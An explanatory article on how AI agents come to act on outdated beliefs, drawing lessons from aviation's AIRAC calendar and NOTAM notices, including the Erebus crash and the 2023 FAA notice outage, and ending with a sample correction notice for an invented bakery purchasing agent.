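# Keeping AI agents from acting on outdated beliefs: methods and lessons from aviation's notice system

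## What a stale belief is and where an agent keeps one

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching files, filling in forms, sending messages and paying bills. It often works through many steps without a person approving each one. Every step depends on things the agent takes to be true, such as an address, a price or the layout of a form. Here, a "belief" is any statement that the agent's actions depend on, wherever the agent keeps it. Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is a separate question.

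A stale belief is one that was correct at first but became false when the world changed. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe an everyday case. A user gives an assistant a phone number and asks it to repay a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo. The agent looks up the number in the contacts, finds the matching Venmo address, sends the money and saves the address in its notes. Some sessions later, the number belongs to a different contact, but the agent sees no message or log entry about the change. When the user makes the same request again, the agent finds its note, skips the lookup and pays the wrong person.

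A stale belief can be defined exactly in their notation, where W is the state of the world that the agent can reach (in their tests, a set of application databases) and g(W) is the correct answer in that state. A belief *a* formed in state W₀ is stale in a later state W₁ when *a* = g(W₀) but *a* ≠ g(W₁).

A hallucination doesn't meet the first half of this definition, because it was never true. In a retrieval error, the agent fetches the wrong record, such as the address of another friend with the same first name, though both records may be current. The Venmo note has neither fault, so the usual defences miss it. Comparing the note with its source reveals no error, because the note accurately records what the agent once saw. Better search doesn't help either, because the note matches the request almost word for word and ranks first in the results.

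Under the second half of the definition, many changes don't make a belief stale. If the friend gets a new profile picture, or the user adds a hundred other contacts, the database changes but the note is still right. An agent that discarded its notes after every such change would soon lose all of them, even though they were still correct.

A belief's age depends on when someone last checked the fact, so an agent that reads a two-year-old price list this morning acquires a two-year-old belief.

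Take an invented case. A bakery leaves its ordering to a purchasing agent, which relies on four facts among many others.

| Belief | Where the agent keeps it | How a change arrives | What a mistake costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flour supplier's bank account | Notes from the last payment | Without warning, unless the supplier writes | The whole payment, perhaps for good |
| The sales tax rate: 20% now, 21% from 1 January | The old rate in the model, the new one in its instructions | Months ahead, with a fixed start date | A wrong invoice, which somebody can correct |
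| The required fields of the bank's payment interface | Documentation that the bakery supplied | With a new version of the interface | A rejected request |
| The opening hours of the shop where a courier collects spare parts | A web page the agent read earlier in the same task | Perhaps as a line on the shop's website | A wasted trip |

### The four places

An agent's oldest beliefs are usually in the model itself. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the facts those weights encode are its trained-in knowledge. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on 9 November, so its newest trained-in knowledge was four to five months old at release.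 The gap is similar for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and a page of the same title from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives a launch date of 8 September.

A model's knowledge can be more out of date in some domains than in others. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The card does not list those domains, so an operator who relies on the March date could overestimate how recent the model's knowledge of a subject is by more than a year and be unable to tell from the card.

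A model's weights stay fixed after release while the world changes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, and will retire it no sooner than 9 June 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. By then, the model's knowledge will be at least sixteen months old. Cheaper models can have even older knowledge. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, still included Claude Haiku 4.5, the least expensive of the four models listed, with a cutoff of February 2025.

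That February date is what Anthropic calls the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. The model has seen some data from the five months in between, but less. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against treating any stated cutoff as a guarantee. Developers mean different things by the term, and some publish no date. When asked, OpenAI's older GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and denied knowledge of later events. After the researchers wrote in its instructions that the cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. They concede that the answer could have been a guess, because newspapers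 were already discussing a visit in October. The only firm limit they offer is the release date, since most developers do not change a model's weights after that.

Trained-in knowledge can be refreshed only by more training, which for the bakery means switching to a newer model. The switch updates all the model's facts at once. Between updates, the model keeps the old tax rate, and if it assumes today's date is earlier than it is, it may treat that rate as current.

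Everything else an agent works from reaches it as text, called its context. Part of that text comes from people: the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions and comes at the start, and any manuals or price lists supplied with it. This material can be an hour old or several years old. Operators use it to fill gaps in trained-in knowledge. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced a notice from a Claude system prompt in August. In it, Anthropic says it suspended access to two models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic adds that this text is the model's only source for these events, because they happened after the training-data cutoff.

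A patch like this can also go out of date, though some wordings last longer than others. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported line from an earlier Claude prompt that names Donald Trump as the current president and gives 20 January 2025 as the date of the inauguration. The date will always be correct, but "current" will eventually be wrong, and the line has no expiry date. Someone has to remember that the line is there and edit it. The bakery's interface documentation has the same weakness, because it is only as current as the last version someone uploaded.

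The third place is agent memory, the notes that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones, sometimes months afterward. Agents keep notes because looking things up takes time and money. An agent that has paid the flour supplier once can pay again without searching for the account number, but by skipping the search it may miss that the number has changed. Ren and Zhang describe current memory systems as arranging notes in layers, in linked collections or in graphs with dates attached. Many of these systems give old notes less weight, or replace a note when a conflicting statement comes in. If none comes in, the account number stays as the agent first recorded it.

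The last place is the task in progress. When an agent opens a web page, file or database, the result stays in its context while it works. These are normally its freshest beliefs, minutes or hours old, and the easiest to refresh, since the agent can usually read the source again. But tasks have become long. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can run engineering work "for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper agents that each take on a piece of the job. An observation from Monday may still be guiding an action on Thursday, and by then a subagent may have changed the file that the lead agent read. The model's context holds up to a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's estimate, and unless the software adds a time to each result, Monday's reading looks the same as one from a minute ago.

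A belief can also lose its date when an agent copies it from one place to another. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a summary of tax rules from its trained-in knowledge and saves it to memory. A month later, the note appears to be one month old, but its facts date from before the training cutoff. A system that judges notes by when they were written will rate this one as fresh.

### Announced and silent change

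How an agent can find out that a belief is stale depends on how the change reaches it. An announced change comes as a message, a version number or a correction. The tax rise is announced with an effective date, the day it starts to apply, so the agent can be wrong by still charging 20 percent in January or by already charging 21 percent in December. Changes to software interfaces are often announced too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it listed three changes that would break programs written for Claude Fable 5, one of which was that a request forcing the model to use a tool now returns an error.

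A silent change produces no signal, so an agent can find it only by checking. In Ren and Zhang's tests, the agent starts each session with the task and the interface documentation, but no change list, version counter, timestamp or error message to indicate that the databases have changed. They argue that most existing methods for maintaining agent memory either wait for a trigger, such as a new document or a user's correction, or check every record at every use, however much work that takes. Without a trigger, the first kind never runs. Comparing the agent's notes with one another doesn't help either, because none of them records the change and they all remain consistent.

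Whether a change is silent depends on what reaches the agent. The flour supplier may well have sent the bakery a letter about its new bank account, but if the owner put the letter in a drawer, the change is still silent to the agent. Other changes are silent only until the agent runs into them. If the bank adds a required field to its payment interface, the agent learns of the field when its next payment request is rejected. A payment to the supplier's old account might not reveal the change, because the account may still be open and accept the money.

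This is why a stale action is generally worse than a stale answer. In Ren and Zhang's terms, a stale answer leaves the user with outdated text, which they may notice and discard. But a stale action has already changed something outside the agent, such as by sending money to the wrong person, sending a message, or deleting files. In their tests, agents that trusted their notes took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target after the databases changed, compared with 1 for agents that kept no notes.

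They write the expected loss from trusting a belief as *p* · *L*, the probability that the belief is out of date times the penalty for being wrong. With invented figures for the bakery, suppose there is a one in 500 chance that the supplier has changed banks since the last payment, and the next payment is €20,000. The expected loss is €40. If there is a one in ten chance that the shop's opening hours have changed, and a wasted courier trip costs €15, the expected loss is €1.50. The bank account is therefore the one to check first, even though the opening hours are fifty times as likely to be stale.

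### Why aviation is a useful comparison

Aviation has worked on the same problem for decades. Pilots, airlines, controllers and airports all act on one shared description of runways, routes and radio frequencies, and that description changes constantly. Planned changes take effect on common dates 28 days apart, under a system called AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control), while temporary or urgent ones go out as notices known as NOTAMs. A mistake can kill people, so when a crew acts on outdated information, official investigators often publish an account of which notice was in force, who had received it and what they did with it. Those accounts are the main reason to look at aviation here. The comparison is limited because aviation covers a bounded set of facts, each country has a known publisher responsible for them, and the readers are professionals trained to read the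 notices. The bakery's agent depends on a supplier, a bank, a tax office and a shop, each of which announces changes in its own way or not at all, and none of which has any duty to tell the agent. Unannounced changes to bank accounts or opening hours are therefore routine for a purchasing agent, whereas an unannounced runway closure means the aviation system has failed.

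## Planned changes on a fixed calendar

An airport that plans to retune a radio beacon or open a new runway usually knows the date months in advance. AIRAC uses that time to get the new information to every reader before the change happens. The rules are in *Annex 15* (2018) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for international flying. The common dates for changes are Thursdays, 28 days apart, and one of them was 8 November 2018. ICAO lists the dates up to 2029.

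The rules cover such things as air routes, controlled airspace boundaries, radio beacon positions and frequencies, approach procedures, runways, and taxiways. ICAO recommends, but does not require, the same dates for some other facts, such as obstacle heights and airport opening hours.

### One change, from the airport to the cockpit

Suppose an Australian airport wants to change a beacon's frequency on 18 March 2027, which is an AIRAC date. The airport, as the originator, sends its request to Airservices Australia, which publishes the country's aeronautical information. Airservices' calendar sets the cut-off for that date at 11 or 26 November 2026, depending on the document, so the airport has to settle the details at least sixteen weeks ahead. If it misses the cut-off, the change moves to the next edition, on 10 June.

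Airservices checks the request and publishes it. Annex 15 requires the information to reach readers at least 28 days before the effective date, here by 18 February. Under a note in the annex, publishers send it out at least 42 days ahead, by 4 February, to allow for delivery. For major changes, such as a new runway at an international airport or a redesigned route network, ICAO recommends that readers have the information 56 days ahead. A short NOTAM points readers to each amendment.

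Next, companies called data houses convert the published text into databases for flight computers. Airlines load these onto their aircraft, which can take days for a whole fleet. Many flight computers have room for two databases, one for the current cycle and one for the next, each labeled with the dates it covers. An aircraft can therefore carry both the old frequency and the new one in the days before 18 March, when the airport retunes the beacon and crews switch to the new database.

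Every reader had the new frequency before it took effect and kept using the old one until then. Nobody's belief became outdated when the frequency changed, because the airport delayed the change until the databases included it. This works only when whoever makes the change can choose the date and is willing to wait.

Annex 15 also requires an authority with no changes for a given date to send a "nil" notification at least one cycle ahead. Otherwise, a reader who received nothing could not tell whether nothing had changed or the message had been lost. The annex forbids authorities from using dates outside the calendar for planned, operationally significant changes that require new charts or database updates, so a database that is correct when a cycle begins stays correct throughout the cycle as far as planned changes go. Once a change has taken effect, the authority must not alter it for at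 least another 28 days, unless the change was temporary.

### When the date slips

Information sent early can turn out to be wrong. If the beacon's new transmitter arrives late, databases in many countries already contain a frequency that nobody is using. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Postponement of Changes to Aeronautical Information* (2022) covers this case. The airport first assesses the safety risks with the people affected. Airservices then announces the delay and the reason by NOTAM, and publishes a supplement that restores the old frequency until a later AIRAC date.

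How well this works depends on when the airport reports the delay. With at least 28 days to go, data houses can usually restore the earlier data in time, and the guidance tells them to keep a copy for this purpose. ICAO's manual for information services warns that with less time, "erroneous information would be presented to flight crews". Charts follow a different production schedule from databases, so the two may also disagree. Pilots can enter only some kinds of navigation data by hand, and in the worst case they cannot fly a procedure that depends on the database.

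The guidance therefore treats a late postponement as a last resort and suggests ways to avoid one. Planners can keep both the old and new information valid for a while, or split a large change into stages. They can also let the new data take effect on time but keep the facility out of use until it is ready. In the beacon's case, the database would then need no correction, and crews would only need to know that the beacon is off.

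An agent that stores future facts needs the same protection. Suppose the bakery's operator writes in the system prompt that sales tax rises to 21 percent on 1 January, and parliament delays the rise in late December. Unless somebody edits the prompt, the agent will overcharge customers from 1 January.

### How fresh a regular refresh keeps a belief

Planned changes can be held until the next date on the calendar, but a supplier won't delay a move to a new bank to suit the bakery. For changes like that, a calendar can only limit how old a belief gets. A simple model shows how much this helps.

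Let λ be the average number of times a fact changes per year. Assume that changes occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate, and that a fact never returns to an earlier value. The chance that a fact has not changed by the time a belief about it is *t* years old is e^(−λt), so the chance that the belief is stale is 1 − e^(−λt).

If the agent refreshes the belief at regular intervals of length *T*, its age climbs from zero to *T* and starts again. Averaging e^(−λt) over that interval gives the average freshness, the share of the time that the belief is correct:

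(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a fact changes once a year on average and is refreshed every 28 days, λT is 28/365, or about 0.077, and the average freshness is about 96 percent. The table shows average freshness for other rates.

| How often the fact changes, on average | Average freshness, refreshed every 28 days | Average freshness, refreshed yearly | Chance that the belief is stale at the end of 28 days |
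| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in ten years | 99.6% | 95% | 0.8% |
| Once a year | 96% | 63% | 7% |
| Once a month | 65% | 8% | 60% |
| Once a week | 25% | 2% | 98% |

A 28-day refresh suits facts that change about once a year or less. An agent would have to refresh a fact that changes weekly about every 13 hours to keep it current 96 percent of the time. Aviation uses NOTAMs for changes that frequent.

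Trained-in knowledge is less fresh than the yearly column shows, because it is already old when the model is released. If a belief starts at age *a*, its average freshness is multiplied by e^(−λa). For Claude Fable 5.2, *a* was about 130 days at release. Over the model's first year of use, its trained-in knowledge of facts that change once a year will be right about 44 percent of the time.

Real changes are less random than the formula assumes. Tax rates tend to change at the start of a year, and planned aviation changes come only on AIRAC dates. For facts like these, the timing of a refresh matters more than its frequency. A database reloaded on every AIRAC date misses no planned change, while one reloaded just as often but two weeks late is wrong about each change for two weeks.

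Changes also come in groups. The flour supplier's bank account, address and contact person may all change in the same week if another company buys the supplier. On average, the bakery's notes could be as fresh as if these facts changed separately, but its mistakes would come all at once.

### The Erebus accident

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight flew into Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed the route in its computer a few hours before departure without telling the crew. Most of what follows comes from *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), by the New Zealand High Court judge Peter Mahon, and from *The Flight Path Controversy*, a page on erebus.co.nz, a website sympathetic to the pilots.

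The airline's first Antarctic flight plans, in 1977, ended near McMurdo Station, an American base, and the direct route from the north crossed Erebus. The following year the airline moved its flight plans onto a computer. By the airline's account, its chief navigator typed a longitude of 164 degrees instead of 166, which shifted the end point about 25 miles west. For the next 14 months, the route ran down McMurdo Sound, which is flat sea ice 40 miles wide.

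On 9 November 1979 Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Cassin attended a briefing and saw a flight plan with these coordinates. Five days later another captain, Simpson, flew the route and noticed that its end point was 27 miles from the military navigation beacon at McMurdo. Simpson said he suggested only that the airline tell crews about the distance, and Mahon accepted his account. But about six hours before Collins's flight left, airline staff moved the end point to the beacon, which put the route back over the volcano.

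The night before, Collins had plotted the old route on a map. The crew's standard check compared the coordinates in the aircraft's computer with the printed flight plan. Both came from the corrected file, so they matched, and the check could not show that Collins's map was out of date. The controllers at McMurdo had old information too. Earlier flight plans had given them the coordinates of the end point, but that day's plan gave only the word "McMurdo". They believed the aircraft would come down the Sound, so they invited it to descend to 1,500 feet. Under low cloud, the snow on the mountainside blended with the pale sky, and the crew saw what looked like miles of flat ice.

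The crew's belief about the route was out of date, since the stored route did run down the Sound at the time of the briefing. The airline then changed the file to correct an apparent error, which made the file more accurate in one sense but made the crew's knowledge of it wrong. In February 1980 the airline's chief executive, Morrie Davis, called the flight plan "accurate and entirely in order", according to erebus.co.nz's *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon*. That may have described the corrected file fairly, but Collins had plotted an earlier version.

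The two official inquiries disagreed about the cause. According to erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*, the chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, blamed the captain's decision to descend below the specified minimum safe height. He acknowledged that the airline had not told the crew about the change, but found no evidence that the coordinates shown at the briefing had misled them. In evidence to Mahon, he agreed that the crew had been mistaken about where their route would take them.

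Mahon cleared the crew. The New Zealand Royal Commission listed ten factors, including the change of route, the cloud and the lack of an official map showing the track, and concluded that the accident would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. It found that the dominant cause was changing the route without telling the crew. Mahon also found that most earlier flights had gone below the minimum height and that people at the airline and the aviation authority knew this.

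The most bitter dispute was over why nobody told the crew. Airline witnesses testified that they had believed the end point was moving only about two miles, too little to mention. Mahon rejected this and accused the airline of "an orchestrated litany of lies". The Court of Appeal held that this accusation went beyond his powers. In 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. It found "inexcusable blunders" by the airline's management but no organised plan to deceive, according to erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement*. It did not reconsider the cause of the crash. Many people still supported Mahon's report, according to *The Erebus disaster* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia.

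The courts overturned the finding of a conspiracy, but Mahon's and Chippindale's accounts of the cause still conflict. Both agreed that the airline had failed to tell the crew about the change. If the airline's witnesses described their reasoning accurately, they judged the size of the change against what they thought the old file contained, and nobody compared the new file with the version the crew had seen. AIRAC would not have caught this, because it covers information that national authorities publish, and this was an airline's own route file. Mahon found almost no written record of the decisions and blamed this for the failure to tell Collins.

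### Release and retirement dates for AI models

AI developers also announce some changes in advance, but they have no common calendar. They release new models at irregular intervals. Anthropic, for example, released versions of Claude Fable in June, September and November 2026. They usually give more warning before retiring old models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026 it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement.

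Anthropic posts these notices on its website and emails customers who use the model through Anthropic's own interface. Its procedure does not require anyone to confirm receipt. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves instead of relying on an email, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the same models on some of their platforms. Aviation's calendar has a similar gap, because the AIRAC rules in Annex 15 set a date by which information must arrive but don't require readers to acknowledge it.

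During the notice period, the old model and its replacement both work, so a developer can test the new one and switch to it on any day. This overlap serves the same purpose as the two databases in the cockpit. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail with an error, so an agent that still has the old name in its notes will learn of the change at its next request. The Erebus crew's computer, by contrast, accepted the new coordinates without any warning.

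OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Its list of shutdowns is sometimes hard to reconcile with that policy. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. In an October thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that this shutdown came "without required notice". The list includes nine shutdown dates between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027, so a developer who uses several models may have to plan several switches within a few months.

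AI developers retire interfaces as well as models. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that on 30 November it would shut down its service for storing reusable prompts, and told developers using it to move the text into their own programs. An agent whose standing instructions were stored there could have lost them if the notice was missed.

Other changes depend on a version number. In the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control the randomness of a model's output, including "temperature". A request that uses any of them now returns an error. Earlier versions of the interface return the error only when a request to a newer model changes one of these settings from its default. A note that "temperature is allowed" can therefore be right for one program and wrong for another on the same day, so both notes and documentation should include the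 interface version and model they apply to. Even when the current manual is available, an agent may write programs that use the old settings because it learned from older examples.

Most of these notices go to the developer and reach the agent only if somebody passes them on. For OpenAI's models, a program can instead request the list of available models and read each one's optional "shutdown_date" field. The bakery's software could do this every morning and warn the owner weeks before a model its agent depends on stops working. It could handle the tax change similarly, by storing 20 percent with an end date of 31 December and 21 percent with a start date of 1 January, then choosing the rate by the date of each sale.

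## Urgent notices between scheduled updates

If a runway's lights fail tonight, pilots learn about it from a NOTAM because they can't wait for the next AIRAC date. *Operating Procedures for Dynamic Data (OPADD)* (Liegeois, 2018), a summary of guidelines from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, lists three uses for these notices: brief temporary changes, longer temporary changes that come up at short notice, and permanent changes that matter to flights and come too suddenly for a regular amendment.

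### One notice, field by field

In August 2002, work on a runway at London Heathrow put some of the runway's lights out of use, and pilots learned of it from NOTAM A1484/02. The table explains that notice part by part, mostly using the key in *ICAO NOTAM Format Example* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States.

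| Part | Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series and number | A1484/02 | Notice 1484 of 2002 in series A |
| Type | NOTAMN | A new notice |
| Q, region | EGTT | The airspace region around London |
| Q, code | QMRXX | Subject: a runway (MR). Condition: see the text (XX) |
| Q, traffic | IV | Flights under instrument rules and under visual rules |
| Q, purpose | NBO | For operators' immediate attention, for pre-flight briefings, about flight operations |
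| Q, scope | A | An airport |
| Q, heights | 000/999 | Default values, because height is irrelevant here |
| Q, position | 5129N00028W005 | A circle around 51°29′ N, 0°28′ W, with a radius of 5 nautical miles |
| A, place | EGLL | Heathrow |
| B, start | 0208231540 | 23 August 2002, 15:40 UTC |
| C, end | 0210310500 EST | 31 October 2002, 05:00 UTC, estimated |
| E, text | RWY 09R/27L DUE WIP NO CENTRELINE, TDZ OR SALS LIGHTING AVBL | Because of work in progress, this runway has no centreline, touchdown-zone or simple approach lights |

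Three other items do not appear in this notice. D gives a schedule, such as nights only, and F and G give the lower and upper limits of a block of airspace.

The Q line is for software. Its code is always the letter Q followed by two letters for the subject and two for the condition. A program can tell from QMRXX that something about a runway has changed, but a person has to read the text to find out what. The FAA's sample notice, for a six-hour runway closure at Chicago O'Hare on 23 June 2021, has the more useful code QMRLC. LC means closed, so a flight-planning program can act on the code alone.

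Programs also use the position and radius to select notices near a planned route. The FAA asks for a precise radius, because a wider circle puts the notice into more briefings. The material for a long-haul flight can already run to 200 pages, according to The New Daily (2023), and crews sometimes overlook the notice that matters. Briefings omit notices with the purpose code M (miscellaneous), which pilots get only on request.

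Coded fields leave little room for error. A position should have eleven characters, but the FAA's key to the O'Hare sample prints only ten. The FAA's *ICAO NOTAM 101 Presentation for Airport Operators* (2022) includes the missing digit. A person would probably overlook the error, but a filter might discard the notice or put it in the wrong place. The older US domestic format has no Q line. It reduces the O'Hare closure to one line with the airport, the runway, the abbreviation "CLSD" and the two times, and software has to work out the rest.

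### How a notice ends

A notice with a firm end time expires then. If something changes sooner, the publisher issues a NOTAMR to replace it or a NOTAMC to cancel it. Under the FAA's *Section 1. General Procedures*, the old notice's number follows either term, so a reader's software can remove the right entry.

The Heathrow notice had an estimated end time, marked EST. Publishers must replace or cancel such a notice before that time, but they sometimes forget. In the United States, these notices have expired at the stated time "regardless of EST" since 15 December 2015, according to the FAA's *Change in EST Usage in Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2015). It states that they "will now auto expire", which implies that they previously stayed in force until somebody removed them. The FAA made the change to match ICAO standards.

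Both defaults have a cost. Suppose the estimated time arrives and the publisher has done nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the lights are still out, *M* the cost of a crew relying on lights that do not work, and *F* the cost of a crew needlessly avoiding a good runway. Letting the notice lapse costs *qM* on average, and keeping it costs (1 − *q*)*F*. Keeping it is therefore better when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

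If *M* is twenty times *F*, this means any *q* above about 5 percent. The formula favours keeping a single safety notice, but it leaves out that current notices become harder to find as forgotten ones accumulate.

Some notices have no end time. When the FAA's System Operations Security office requests certain notices, staff write PERM instead of an end date and cancel the notice only if that office asks.

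Long-lasting information belongs in the regular publications, and ICAO limits notices to three months. A temporary change that will last that long should go into a supplement. Notices about permanent changes, and notices with an estimated end, should also be replaced by another publication within three months. The Heathrow notice was due to last 69 days, within the limit. ICAO's *AIS AIM Implementation Task Force Outcomes* reminded governments of these rules in a discussion of "NOTAM proliferation", and noted that the region had made poor progress on some basic requirements of Annex 15 that had been in force for decades.

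Messages can also go missing. NOTAMs have no central worldwide database, so readers build their own lists from the messages they receive, and a lost message makes a list wrong. Within each region, publishers number the notices in each series consecutively, starting again at 0001 every year, so a reader who has notices 1484 and 1486 can ask for 1485. Publishers also send a checklist of all the notices still in force, as a NOTAM with the code K, at least once a month under ICAO's rules. If the checklist includes a number that the reader doesn't have, the reader missed a notice. If the reader has a number that the checklist omits, the reader probably missed a cancellation.

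A short notice called a trigger NOTAM accompanies each AIRAC amendment. It describes the change, takes effect with it and stays in briefings for 14 days. For the beacon that the Australian airport retunes on 18 March 2027, crews would see the reminder until the start of April.

### The outage of January 2023

At 8:28 p.m. Eastern time on 10 January 2023, the FAA became unable to send new or amended notices, according to FAA advisories that Fortune (2023) reported. Pilots could still view the notices issued before then, in a list that looked normal but lacked anything new.

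*Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, submitted to a Senate committee, gives the fullest account of the failure. The older of the notice system's two parts collected notices from all sources and ran on 30-year-old software. There were three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City. Technicians worked through the night on repairs, which included switching to a backup. Early on 11 January the system seemed to have recovered, but formatting problems persisted, and managers ordered a rebuild of the databases.

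On 11 January the FAA (2023) traced the outage to a damaged database file. On 19 January it reported that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the main database and a backup. The FAA did not explain how the damaged file and the deletion were related. AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights (UPDATED)* reported one corrupted file in both the main and backup systems. The FAA's remedy is consistent with that report. It added a delay to the synchronisation so that bad data in one database cannot affect a backup. It also now requires more than one person to be present for work on the database.

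A backup that copies every change immediately protects against a broken machine but not against a mistaken deletion, because it copies the deletion too. If a faulty clean-up deletes the bakery's supplier notes from an agent's memory, a synchronised copy will lose them at the same moment, so the operator also needs an older copy.

Flights continued through the night while the FAA ran a telephone hotline. Nolen knew of no operational effects during that time. Fortune reported that the morning traffic then overwhelmed the hotline. At about 7:15 a.m., nearly eleven hours after the failure, Nolen halted all departures in the country. The FAA said that morning that it did so to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information".

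Normally, a pilot who finds no notice about a runway can assume it is in its usual state. During the outage, the absence of a notice could also mean that an airport had closed the runway but couldn't issue a notice, and the pilot's list looked the same either way. The hotline and calls to individual airports could supply the missing information for a few flights at night, but not for a whole morning's traffic.

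Departures resumed early at Newark and Atlanta to relieve congestion. According to Nolen, the nationwide stop ended at 9:07 a.m., after 1 hour and 52 minutes, although the FAA said in an 8:50 a.m. statement that it was already over. AVweb reported about 5,000 delayed flights. At the U.S. Senate hearing, a senator cited more than 1,300 cancelled flights and more than 9,500 delayed ones, and called the stop the first national one since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

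### The replacement system

Congress had been asking the FAA to modernise its notices since 2012, and Nolen expected much of the work to be complete by mid-2025. FedScoop's *After 2023 outage that paused flights nationwide, FAA now has backup system* (2024) reports that the agency set up a contingency system in the meantime. The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)* describes the permanent replacement, a cloud service from the contractor CGI Federal that takes over from both older systems and exchanges data in close to real time. The FAA first deployed it in September 2025 and switched over to it on 18 April 2026.

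The new service changes how the FAA distributes notices but does little so far to make them easier to read. According to the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*, the agency will schedule its move to the ICAO format only after the transition is complete. Pilots can filter and sort notices, but the FAA leaves it to outside software companies to rank them by importance and provide plain-language versions.

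Problems in other parts of the air traffic system can still stop flights. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* attributes another national halt, on 13 November 2026, to a technical problem. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the halt lasted about five hours and that sources blamed an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system.

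### Facts added to a system prompt

The closest thing to a NOTAM for an AI model is a line in its system prompt. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompts for its chat apps. The 9 November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and adds several later facts. These still include the passage about the June export controls that Willison had quoted three months earlier, on 9 August.

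Anthropic calls this passage a "notice" and includes a link to its own statement. Claude is to confirm the events if a user asks, and to look for newer information when it can search.

| Feature | NOTAM | Anthropic's notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Consecutive within a series | None |
| Scope | Place, radius, subject code, kind of traffic | Two named models, for use when someone asks |
| Start | Date and time | Dates of the events, but none for the notice itself |
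| End | Date and time, an estimate, or PERM | None |
| Replacement | Names the old notice | Anthropic issues a new version of the whole prompt |
| Acknowledgement | None | None |

Some of these gaps do little harm. The model receives the whole prompt, so it doesn't need a checklist to find out which lines are current. Since the passage describes past events with their dates, most of it will stay true. But Anthropic also writes that "things may have developed since this notice", and the notice has no date of issue, so the model can't tell how old it is. It can infer only that Anthropic wrote the passage on or after 1 July, the latest date in it.

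The lack of an end date matters more in another part of the same prompt, where Anthropic explains that Claude Opus 5 may be answering because a safeguard redirected the user's request from another model. Anthropic adds that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" That phrase appears in both the 30 October and 9 November versions, and it will eventually be wrong, like "current" in the older line about President Trump.

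Other lines are better protected from going stale. On 30 October, the prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and added the new name to the prompt the same day. Another line directs people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because the NEDA helpline has closed permanently. This line works much like a permanent NOTAMR. It names both the old source and the new one, which is useful because a model may have learned the old helpline from many web pages.

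The published prompts are not a full list of what a model has been told. When Willison asked Claude about a section missing from the published text, Claude replied that the software adds further blocks for features such as memory and web search. Operators who write their own system prompts can keep a full list of what they have told the model if they number and date each correction.

### A model notice for the purchasing agent

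In the bakery example, suppose parliament announces on 29 December that the tax rise will be delayed, probably until 1 March. The operator could edit the system prompt, but the agent may have copied the old date into its notes. A separate notice can correct both the prompt and the notes. All the details here are invented.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | TAX 0004/26 | With consecutive numbers, software can detect a missing notice |
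| Type | Replaces TAX 0003/26, "21 percent from 1 January 2027" | A NOTAMR names the notice it replaces. Without this field, the agent could hold two conflicting rates |
| Subject and condition | Sales tax rate; increase postponed | Software can act on a code such as QMRLC without interpreting text |
| Scope | Domestic invoices and price quotes | Too wide a radius puts a NOTAM into briefings where it is irrelevant |
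| Issued | 29 December 2026, 16:00 | Anthropic's notice has no such date, so its age is unclear |
| In force from | On receipt | The agent may already be preparing January invoices |
| End | 28 February 2027, estimated | Item C separates estimated ends from firm ones |
| Review | The owner, by 22 February | A US notice with an estimated end lapses if its publisher forgets it |
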